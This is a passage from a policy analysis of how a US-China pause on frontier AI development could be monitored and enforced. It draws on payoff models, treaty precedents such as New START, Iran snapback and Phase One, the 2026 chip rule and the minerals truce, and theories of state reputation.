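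| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, and the agreement becomes worth less than that in month 18.9. By then, catch-up time has fallen to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window because the two limits on monitoring meet there. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would find it worthwhile, though the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

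The last date at which cooperation is supportable depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, that date is month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last date is month 10.9. In this model, the date would stop getting closer if the agreement also stopped the stock of chips from growing.

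Any delay between receiving a finding and restarting development shortens the window. A one-month delay moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Each month of delay takes about four months off the agreement because catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. The usual legal procedures are slow by this standard. The trend in Gan's figures suggests that a government that waited out the Vienna Convention's three-month objection period could keep the agreement only until about month seven. The four months' withdrawal notice that Finke recommends would move that date to about month four.

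The result also depends heavily on how far apart the two countries are. If the follower has as much research capacity as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months without using the leader's ideas. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement can start only if monitoring is much cheaper. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months, which is shorter than the critical window, so with Gan's other numbers the agreement would not be worth its cost even on the first day.

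Gan suggests making the pause more valuable by having both countries do the same safety research and verify it. In the example, this raises $C$ from 2.5 to 2.6 and keeps cooperation supportable until month 25.5. Gan leaves $T$ unchanged, arguing that a follower that broke out would return to its own weaker safety programme. But the follower would keep what it had learned during the pause. That would make a breakout less dangerous and therefore more tempting, so the true gain is probably smaller.

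### Whether the injured state would restart

Deterrence in this model works only if the cheater believes the injured state would restart development. By the time the finding arrives, the injured state has already paid for the monitoring, so it only has to choose between $R$ and $S$. If it restarts and survives the race, it can expect to recover half of strategic control, but restarting also adds development costs and increases the danger to its survival. With the payoffs above, the benefit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while the development costs (0.6) and added danger (0.2) total 0.8. Restarting is therefore the better choice, which makes the threat credible.

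The threat to restart development isn't credible if a race is much more dangerous. Gan simulates a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The benefit of restarting is then only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost. The injured state would do better by not restarting, and because the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it from breaking the agreement. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. In this scenario, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

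Gan also tries a milder scenario, in which a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat is credible immediately, but pausing avoids so little danger that the agreement is worthwhile only until month 0.1, or for about three days. This kind of agreement seems to work only if both governments fear a race enough to avoid it, but not so much that neither would join one.

### How far to trust the numbers

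Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not forecasts. Modest changes in the assumptions would overturn them. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, with everything else the same, the critical window would be 12.5 months and the agreement would never start. The dates also depend on the assumption that a race would split control evenly. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fall to month 2.9. Since the United States has far more compute than China, assuming an even split may make the agreement look more viable than it is. Under all these changes, a shorter window still requires more monitoring, and growing compute still shortens the window.

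In the model, monitoring findings are always true, and both sides see them. If false alarms were possible, a government might restart the race even though the other side had kept the agreement. The model's cost of monitoring also covers only resources, not the other military secrets inspectors might learn.

Gan also treats each country as a single actor that compares expected values. Real governments have ministries that hide things from one another and leaders who may care more about the next two years than the next twenty. A leader in political trouble might take a gamble that the model rules out.

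A more surprising assumption is that a temporary lead would be decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and meets no response for the full 36 months does overtake the leader's frozen model. But once it is ahead, it has nobody to learn from and slows down. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth $T$ only if being ahead for a while is enough, perhaps because the follower could use its lead to cripple the other country's programme. If only finishing first counts, the agreement is safer than the payoffs imply, because the follower has much less reason to cheat.

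Even when every condition holds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing course alone. If each expects the other to cheat, both will. The model shows that two compliant states could bear the burden of staying compliant, but it doesn't cover how they would come to expect compliance from each other.

### The argument that neither side wants to cheat

All of this assumes that a successful breakout is worth more than mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is not. They accept, for the sake of argument, the view of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They then argue that such a project would endanger the state pursuing it in three ways. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.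 A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would make that more likely. Finally, the few people in charge of the project could overthrow their own government.

A state that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, itself included. The order of payoffs would then be C > T > R > S, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The state would still do best to race if its rival raced, but it would now do better to pause if its rival paused, so it would cheat only if it expected the other to cheat.

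Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for pausing while the other builds. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) Let $q$ be the chance that the other state is complying. Pausing is worth $10q$ on average, and advancing is worth $2q + (1-q)$. Pausing is better whenever $q$ is above 1/9, so a state can do better by complying even if it thinks the other is probably cheating. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and that an agreement would be unlikely to need enforcement. In their view, states would mainly need to assure each other that they were rational and understood the danger.

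They also describe how a state could decide to race. Suppose American leaders are 90 percent confident that they could control a superintelligence, and think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider losing control as bad as falling under China's power, they will build, because building carries a 10 percent risk, compared with 20 percent if they hold back. An agreement would change their minds if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, even if it didn't bring that chance close to zero.

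A strength of the argument is that it accepts the premise of those who favour racing, that the weapon would be powerful enough to justify a race, and points out that such a weapon would also be terrifying to own. But the argument shows less about enforcement than it seems to, because building alone is unattractive partly because the other side might attack. Katzke and Futerman write that the spectre of such conflict "may be enforcement enough", so their agreement does have an enforcement mechanism, the threat of war. International law forbids using force as a countermeasure. The threat also has to be believable, and a government might well hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

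The low threshold of 1/9 also depends on the gap between $C$ and $T$, which could be small even if a race would be terrible. Some of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe comes from haste, and a state building in secret while its rival stands still would have less need to hurry. If building alone were worth 9 instead of 2, pausing would be better only if the chance that the rival complies were above one half. The two governments may also weigh the danger that building poses to their own political systems differently. Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned with liberal democracy. China's leaders have less to fear from concentrated power as such, though they might fear the general or engineer who ended up holding it.

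Their argument also applies only to superintelligence. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A compute agreement would cover many steps short of superintelligence, and a training run slightly above the ceiling brings some advantage with little risk of ending the world. A state that sincerely wanted nobody to build superintelligence could still be tempted to cheat on those smaller steps.

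### What would tell the two situations apart

Abraham and colleagues reduce the disagreement to one comparison. Two equal countries can each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, and acceleration by either brings a risk whose expected cost to each is $H$. Let $V$ be how much better it is to arrive first than second, and $x$ the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to $1-x$. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

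$$(0.5-x)\,V > H,$$

and a coordination game, which is in effect a trust dilemma, if the inequality runs the other way. If $x$ is 0.2, for example, acceleration adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning. Cheating is then tempting only if the expected harm is less than 30 percent of the value of coming first.

The design of the agreement can change the left side. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could check or enforce an agreement's terms, uses a similar test, under which the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. The right side depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is. In Root's game too, cooperation can become possible once the calculation includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous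 systems.

A fairly small change to Gan's payoffs would remove the temptation to break the agreement. They assume a 20 percent chance of catastrophe after a lone breakout. If the chance were above 34 percent and nothing else changed, $T$ would fall below $C$. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the danger comes from two rivals rushing or from the system itself. If a careful developer with no competitor could keep control of the system, a breakout would remain tempting however deadly a race would be.

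Technical research could help show whether the two governments face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. If models escaped control even when developers took their time and used the best available methods, that would suggest a trust dilemma, provided both governments believed the results. Reliable methods of control would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Progress in safety could therefore make an agreement both less urgent and more tempting to break.

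The behaviour of governments is harder to interpret. The present race does not show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because in both a state races if it expects its rival to. Trump's reluctance to slow down is consistent with either. How a government acted when it believed its rival had really stopped would be more informative, because it would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a trust dilemma. Private risk assessments, or orders given to a classified programme, would reveal more than speeches, but the other side rarely sees them.

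An offer to open the largest data centres to inspection would also be some evidence of good faith, though a refusal could again have innocent reasons. Signing an agreement proves very little. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which adversaries accepted restraint because they recognised a shared danger, but the Soviet Union, an original party, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

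The two governments may see different risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that they see the same ones, and list this among the limits of their model. If only one of Beijing and Washington feared catastrophe, the other would be tempted to cheat, and the fearful one would have to guard against it. Enforcement becomes unnecessary only if both governments see the danger and each is confident that the other does. Since neither can inspect the other's beliefs, it is safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma. If that is wrong, the two states will have spent too much on monitoring, but a state that wrongly assumed a trust dilemma might discover a breakout too late to respond.

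## Counter-measures agreed in advance

If a government discovers that the other side has a hidden cluster and the agreement doesn't specify a response, the government has to devise one during a crisis. Its officials will argue over whether to resume training, cut off chip sales or only complain, and the other government will have to guess what they will decide. The two states could settle most of this when they sign by listing the likely violations and, for each one, what the injured side may do, how soon, and when it must stop.

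A written response gives a government tempted to cheat a fairly definite idea of the penalty. It also saves the injured side time, because its lawyers and allies will already have accepted the plan. In Gan's model, each month of delay shortens a pause by about four months. A written response may also keep a quarrel small. If both sides agreed beforehand that a late declaration entitles the other to ten extra inspections, demanding them won't look like the start of something worse. But a government that thinks it is about to lose everything is unlikely to stop at the agreed response.

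### How much a penalty adds

In Gan's example, a state caught breaking out loses nothing except the agreement itself. Both states then race, and each gets $R$, or 1.0. Adding a penalty $K$ is an extension of the model, and the figures that follow are not Gan's. The cheater now gets $R-K$ if a finding reaches the other side in time, and still gets $T$ if none does. If $p$ is the chance of a finding in time, cheating does not pay when

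$$p\,(R-K) + (1-p)\,T \leq C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \geq 1-\frac{C-R+K}{T-R+K}.$$

The required chance is 32 percent with no penalty (1 − 1.5/2.2) and 22 percent with a penalty of 1 (1 − 2.5/3.2).

Deterrence then takes less monitoring, so the agreement can survive a shorter response window. The temptation $\xi$ falls from 0.383 to ln(3.2/2.5), or 0.247. Since neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month, the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 0.247/0.0556, or about 4.4 months. On the trend in Gan's figures, the follower's catch-up time reaches that level at about month 30, so cooperation could last almost a year longer.

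| Penalty $K$ | Chance of detection needed | Critical window (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.3 |

A penalty of 1 is enormous, though, because on Gan's scale a country's survival is worth 1, and so is everything it can expect from a race. It is hard to imagine a tariff coming close to that. A penalty of 0.1 would prolong cooperation by only about six weeks. Finke likewise assumes that only minor material penalties would bind the great powers unless each could shut off the other's chips.

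Penalties that change the race itself can be larger. With Gan's numbers, each percentage point of strategic control is worth 0.024 to a state that is racing. If losing access to foreign chips cut the cheater's expected share of control from 50 to 40 percent, the cheater would lose 0.24 and the injured state would gain the same amount.

The two states would also have to decide how to use the extra deterrence. If they cut monitoring until the chance of detection was only 22 percent, a reckless government that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 78 percent of the time, up from 68 percent. They might do better to keep the original monitoring and treat the penalty as a safety margin. With a 32 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 1, cheating is worth 2.18 on average and complying is worth 2.5 before monitoring costs. Cheating would then be the better choice only if an unanswered breakout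 were worth more than 3.67, instead of the 3.2 Gan assumes. Since neither government knows how much the other values a breakout, that margin is probably worth more than the savings from reduced monitoring.

### Responding in kind

The simplest penalty is to stop doing whatever the other side has stopped doing. Each government can judge whether the response is proportionate, and neither has to bring in another dispute. The United States did this in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

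In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the New START treaty. Russia had been refusing inspections since the previous August, and it now stopped sharing the data the treaty required, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own twice-yearly data in March, and on 1 June it stopped telling Russia where American missiles and launchers were. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing measurements from missile tests. American officials told Russia about these steps in advance, called them proportionate, and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. They continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement.

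Russia never complied again, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection. The American response stayed limited, and while the treaty was in force neither government announced that it was abandoning the warhead limits. But the response put little pressure on Russia, which had already decided it could do without American data.

Responding in kind would also be a problem for inspections under an AI agreement. If each government closed its data centres to the other's inspectors, monitoring might fall below the level needed to deter a breakout. Resuming development is a much stronger response in kind, but it ends the pause. Responses in kind offer few good options between these two.

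A compute agreement could fill part of the gap with smaller penalties of the same sort. A state caught running an undeclared cluster might lose the right to operate an equal number of declared chips for six months, or have to accept permanent inspectors at more of its sites. These penalties would restore some of what the violation took away. But they require the offender's cooperation, so the agreement would also need a harsher response for a state that refused.

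### Using trade as a penalty

A penalty in another field doesn't have to affect AI development. The United States could raise tariffs or refuse to sell chips, and China could stop selling minerals that American manufacturers need. Whether this would work depends partly on how much each country depends on the other. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an undergraduate prize essay, sets out three conditions for success from the work of William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be modest enough for the target to accept.

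Chinese gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, meets the second condition very well. China accounted for 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American chips meet the condition less well, since China can make some chips itself and smuggle in others. As the essay argues, controls on American chips have also strengthened Beijing's wish to become self-sufficient.

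The third condition is the hardest to meet in an AI agreement. A threat to withhold gallium might persuade Washington to correct a false declaration or admit an inspector. But if American leaders thought a secret programme would decide who dominated the century, they would probably pay more for gallium. Trade penalties are therefore better suited to small violations than to the breakout in the arithmetic above.

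The United States also has to be sparing with chip controls if it wants to use them as a penalty. Controls already in force give Beijing no reason to comply with an AI agreement, because it suffers from them whether or not it complies. To create a threat, Washington would have to relax some controls when the agreement began and promise to restore them after a violation. That would be hard to sell to Americans who think the controls keep the United States ahead, and Sheehan warns against trading chips for safety promises.

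### Who sets the penalty in motion

An agreement can specify a response to violations but let the injured state decide whether to use it. That discretion helps if the violation was an accident, but it also gives the violator time to try to avoid the penalty through pleas, threats or promises. An automatic penalty removes that opportunity. The best-known attempt at an automatic penalty is the snapback of United Nations sanctions on Iran, which, unlike a bilateral agreement, had the advantage of involving more than two states.

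In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Under the Council's resolution, any state still taking part in the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but a veto could not stop these from returning, because only a new resolution could do that.

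Britain, France and Germany reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the UN Security Council's fifteen votes. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but only after three European governments decided to use it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States left. The Europeans waited six years, partly because they hoped to save what was left of the deal, and acted seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Russia and China then declared the return of sanctions void. The legal duty to impose sanctions was restored without a new Council vote, but the Council couldn't make either country stop trading with Iran.

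Two states could agree that the licence of every large data centre expires unless both governments renew it, for example each quarter. If Washington suspected that a Chinese site was breaking the rules, it could decline to renew the licence, and Beijing would have to resolve the concern or shut the site down. Washington would not need to prove a violation, so the agreement would not need an adjudicator. But either government could also use the renewal date to demand concessions on other issues. A data centre could also physically keep running after its licence lapsed, so enforcement would still depend on Beijing obeying or on controls built into the hardware.

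The two states must also decide whether to start with small penalties or go straight to the largest. Starting small makes sense when the violation may be a mistake, because it gives the accused state time to explain itself. In a breakout, though, it uses up the time the injured state has to respond. The agreement could avoid this by matching each penalty to the seriousness of the violation, so that the injured state doesn't have to try every smaller penalty first. A late declaration might bring extra inspections, while a large secret training run would allow the other side to resume development at once.

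### Penalties that hurt both sides

Suppose China breaks an agreement that specifies an American tariff as the response. The tariff would also raise prices for American buyers. In Gan's one-round game, the injured state restarts development because that leaves it better off. It has no such reason to add a penalty that costs it money and doesn't change the race. A rival that understands this will ignore the threat, however clearly the agreement states it.

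The United States and China have already tried a bilateral dispute process with no tribunal. In the Phase One trade deal, signed on 15 January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. A complaint would go first to an office in the government accused of the violation and then, over a few months, up to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they couldn't agree, the complaining government could suspend one of its obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other government could not retaliate if it thought the complainant had acted in good faith. If it suspected bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the deal.

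The dispute chapter was a clever attempt to stop a trade war from restarting, but nobody really tested it. By the end of 2021 China had bought less than three-fifths of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. The United States complained, held talks and kept its existing tariffs, but it did not impose a penalty under the chapter for the missing purchases. It opened a formal investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, under American trade law, six days before Trump met Xi in South Korea.

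The pandemic gave China a plausible excuse, and the deal provided for consultations after unforeseeable events. But the United States also had no good penalties available. New tariffs would have raised costs for American importers. If China had called the tariffs an act of bad faith, its permitted response was to end the deal, which also covered intellectual property and access for American farmers. That rule was meant to prevent escalation, but it made even a modest penalty risky.

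A violator can also offer to start again. After China failed to buy the goods, both countries could do better by talking about future purchases than by punishing the failure. The threat of a permanent race in the repeated version of Gan's example has the same problem. Once someone has cheated, racing gives each side 1.0 a round, while a fresh agreement would give each 2.5. If both sides expect to forgive a violation, the threat deters cheating much less.

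One solution is a penalty that the injured state wants to collect. Suppose a caught cheater has to pause for one round while the injured state advances, after which both go back to pausing. The injured state gets 3.2 from that round, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The cheater gets only 0.6, but it accepts if it cares enough about returning to the agreement. Complying pays if a state gives the next round a weight of at least

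$$\frac{T-C}{C-S} = \frac{0.7}{1.9} \approx 0.37,$$

compared with 0.32 when the threat is a permanent race. Deterrence is slightly weaker, but the threat is easier to believe.

Requiring the offender to pause development while the other side continues works only if the progress made during the pause is not decisive. Otherwise the offender would lose the race by complying, and it would probably resume development instead. For a smaller violation, the offender could halve its permitted training compute for three months while the other side carries on as before. A penalty is more believable if it transfers an advantage to the other side rather than merely destroying one, provided that the amount is small enough for the offender to bear.

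### The trade truce and the November chip rule

The current trade truce between the United States and China suspends penalties until set dates, after which they would return unless the two countries renewed the suspensions. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for American chip controls. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. Both countries also suspended some tariffs and other measures until 10 November that year.

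Although China had not kept all its promises, Washington agreed in September 2026 to extend the wider truce, but only by two months, to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, China was meeting its commitment to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Beijing had wanted a longer extension, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, but Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to the Chinese foreign ministry, said China could live with two months because the Americans couldn't replace its rare earths in that time. A short renewal puts little pressure on a government whose leverage will outlast the renewal.

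The truce also rested on an unwritten bargain. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials had already complained that magnet shipments were too small and too slow when Washington released a new rule on chips on 16 November.

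The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure used in American export controls, or roughly 760 H100s. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies already renting that much computing power to Chinese customers have until February to get a licence or stop serving them. Strict enforcement would hurt China, because remote access supplies an estimated 24 percent of its AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

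China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that the rule violated the two leaders' understandings, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China already had a strong penalty available, because the suspension of its minerals ban would expire on 27 November if it did nothing. But on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January.

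Beijing may be waiting. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that China kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to American military users. Beijing may also have hoped to use divisions in Washington. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's syndicated report on the Shenzhen summit that Beijing wanted to preserve its relationship with Trump, and that reimposing controls on rare earths would end the truce.

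The decision shows how easily a government can postpone an automatic penalty when carrying it out would do it more harm than waiting. It does not prove that China's threat was empty, since China's export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025 and Beijing can still refuse to renew the suspension in January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

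An AI agreement could at least be clearer about what counts as a violation. Because the bargain is unwritten, American officials can describe the chip rule as closing a loophole in old controls, while Chinese officials can call it a new restriction. If the two governments wanted to use chip supply as a reward for complying with a compute limit, they would need to define the permitted supply and say which changes to export rules would break the deal.

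### Complaints and protective action in the Scher draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a much more explicit and much faster procedure than Phase One does. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's order. During those hours, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

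In the best case, inspectors could enter a suspect building about a week after the complaint. In Gan's example, a week's delay shortens the pause by about a month, while a Phase One complaint that took three months would shorten it by about a year.

The Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the accused can block the inspection, or use its consent to bargain over who may enter and which rooms they may see. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. It is hard to see how a two-member council could find one member in violation without that member's agreement.

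Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft agreement, a state can take a Protective Action without the Council's permission. If it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them by military force. Unless the matter is urgent, it should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The team describes the sequence as running from sanctions through cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware.

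Scher and colleagues try to limit the danger of such a broad permission by requiring the acting state to publish a statement of its purpose, the assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seek territory or a change of government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

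The promise not to retaliate resembles the good-faith clause in Phase One but is far more demanding. The Chinese and American governments would each have to accept a strike by the other on their own territory as legitimate enforcement of a treaty. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence, because the law on countermeasures forbids force. The accused state would surely dispute whether self-defence covers an attack on a training run that has not yet produced a dangerous system.

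The threat might still deter, since a government can't be certain that its rival would hold back. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly so that nobody misjudges the consequences. But the clause is most useful against a small country outside the agreement. Between two nuclear powers, a penalty that could start a war is credible only for a violation almost as frightening as the war. The draft's milder measures cover smaller breaches, but a divided Council may never approve them.

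### Leaving the agreement

If complaints and penalties fail, a state can withdraw and resume development. In Gan's model, the threat of this response deters cheating. A notice period delays the response unless the agreement lets the injured state suspend its obligations before its withdrawal takes effect.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period with a different threat in mind. In this scenario, a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities, and members need enough time to stay ahead. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction so far, although the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent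 an outsider's build-up, and warns that construction could become faster.

A four-month wait is long for a member that has just caught the other cheating. The critical window in Gan's example is 6.89 months, so the wait would leave less than three months to find the violation. That margin disappears as the pause continues and the follower's catch-up time shrinks. With a penalty of 1, such an agreement would last until about month 13 instead of about month four, but only if the injured state imposed the penalty.

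Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. At the start of Gan's pause, a follower needs exactly that long to catch up, so a leader that waited out the notice before restarting would have no response window left. However, the draft requires a departing state to spend the year surrendering its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable, so withdrawal is not a way to rejoin the race. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. An injured state that left would give up its own computing power while the cheater might keep some, so the injured state would almost certainly ignore the rule or use force instead.

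Governments can also get around notice periods. In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway.

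The United States acted more openly when it accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 2 February 2019 it both gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations. It formally remained a party until August, but the treaty no longer restrained it.

An AI agreement could set separate rules for leaving without a complaint and for responding to a violation. A state with no complaint against the other would have to give several months' notice, so that it couldn't leave overnight just because one of its companies had made a breakthrough. A state that found a major violation could suspend the compute limit within days and offer to restore it if the other side stopped and admitted inspectors. The weakness is that each government would still decide for itself whether a major violation had occurred.

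## Loss of reputation as a penalty

An injured state has to impose a tariff or suspend a limit itself, and it may decide that doing so would harm its own interests too much. But a violator can also suffer without anyone deciding to punish it, because others stop believing its promises. A state's reputation is what others believe about whether it will keep its word, based on its record.

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) distinguishes loss of reputation from retaliation by the injured state and from pressure that governments apply in an unrelated field. Governments that no longer trust a violator cooperate less wherever another broken promise would hurt them most, while governments applying pressure cut cooperation wherever that will hurt the violator most. For example, if Japan stopped sharing test results with China after a violation because it expected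 China to leak them, China would have lost reputation, but if Japan did so to make China comply, that would be pressure. The distinction matters in practice because publicising a violation can damage the violator's reputation but adds little to retaliation by a victim who already knows.

### Who has to react

Suppose the Chinese government hid a large cluster from American inspectors. It would suffer a reputational penalty only if outsiders learned of the cluster and blamed the government rather than a rogue company. They would also have to respond by withholding something the government valued.

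Other governments could refuse to sign new agreements with the violator, or demand more inspections first. Allies could share less intelligence and technology, which matters to Washington because Dutch and Japanese firms make equipment that advanced chip factories need. Investors could charge more for loans or build their data centres elsewhere. The violator's own voters could turn against it, and its companies could hesitate to rely on its next agreement, though both threats are probably weaker in Beijing than in Washington. The other party to the agreement would be watching most closely, but its loss of trust is hard to tell apart from retaliation.

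### Why a good name is worth something

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) argues that a state whose promises others believe can get more in return for them, so it will give up some immediate gains to keep its good name. In Guzman's model, a state's reputation is the largest temptation that others expect it to resist. The state loses reputation when it gives in to a smaller temptation than that, and gains reputation when it resists a larger one. It gains no reputation by keeping a promise it has no temptation to break. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other.

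In Gan's example of a pause, the temptation to break out is 0.7, the difference between the payoffs from an unanswered breakout (3.2) and mutual restraint (2.5). If others expected a trustworthy government to resist a temptation of up to 1.0, a breakout would shock them and damage the cheater's reputation. If they thought no government would resist more than 0.5, they would expect the breakout and learn nothing from it. Guzman accepts that when the incentive to cheat is strong enough, everyone expects cheating and there is no reputational penalty. He also says that other considerations overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. He claims only that reputation adds some weight in favor of compliance, which can be decisive when the other considerations are close to balanced.

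Downs and Jones agree that reputation matters but think its effects are narrower. In their theory, when a state breaks a promise, others trust it less only on promises that are subject to similar pressures and that it values no more than the broken one. When the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills, officials at each organisation planned according to its payment record with their own organisation. If China hid a training run, other states would therefore doubt its other promises about military technology, but probably not its fisheries agreements.

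Guzman replies that having a separate reputation in each policy area can strengthen some of a state's promises. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more. This effect helps an AI agreement only if both governments expect to want more AI agreements later.

Other parts of Downs and Jones's theory are more encouraging. They expect reputation to support compliance most in trade and security, where a major shock is likely to affect other agreements too. They also expect a state to lose more trust by breaking an important agreement than by breaking a minor one. When the victim is a great power, smaller countries have particular reason to worry, since the violator probably values its agreements with them even less. If China cheated the United States on AI, for example, Vietnam would have good reason to doubt China's commitments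 to it.

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that reputations belong to states but governments make the decisions. A government with two years left in office has little reason to protect a reputation that will benefit its successors. A dictator with strong support at home may look further ahead, but one facing a revolt may not. Outsiders also know that governments change. If they blame a violation on one president, the next can repair the damage fairly easily, so the violation harms the country less. If they blame the country's constitution, no single government can do much about the country's reputation, so it has little reason to try.

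Brewster also doubts that countries would shut out a violator whose cooperation they need. Excluding a country that missed its emissions targets from the next climate agreement would be worse for the climate than the original violation. Similarly, if China broke a compute agreement, the United States would distrust it but would still need it to join any replacement.

### Evidence from money

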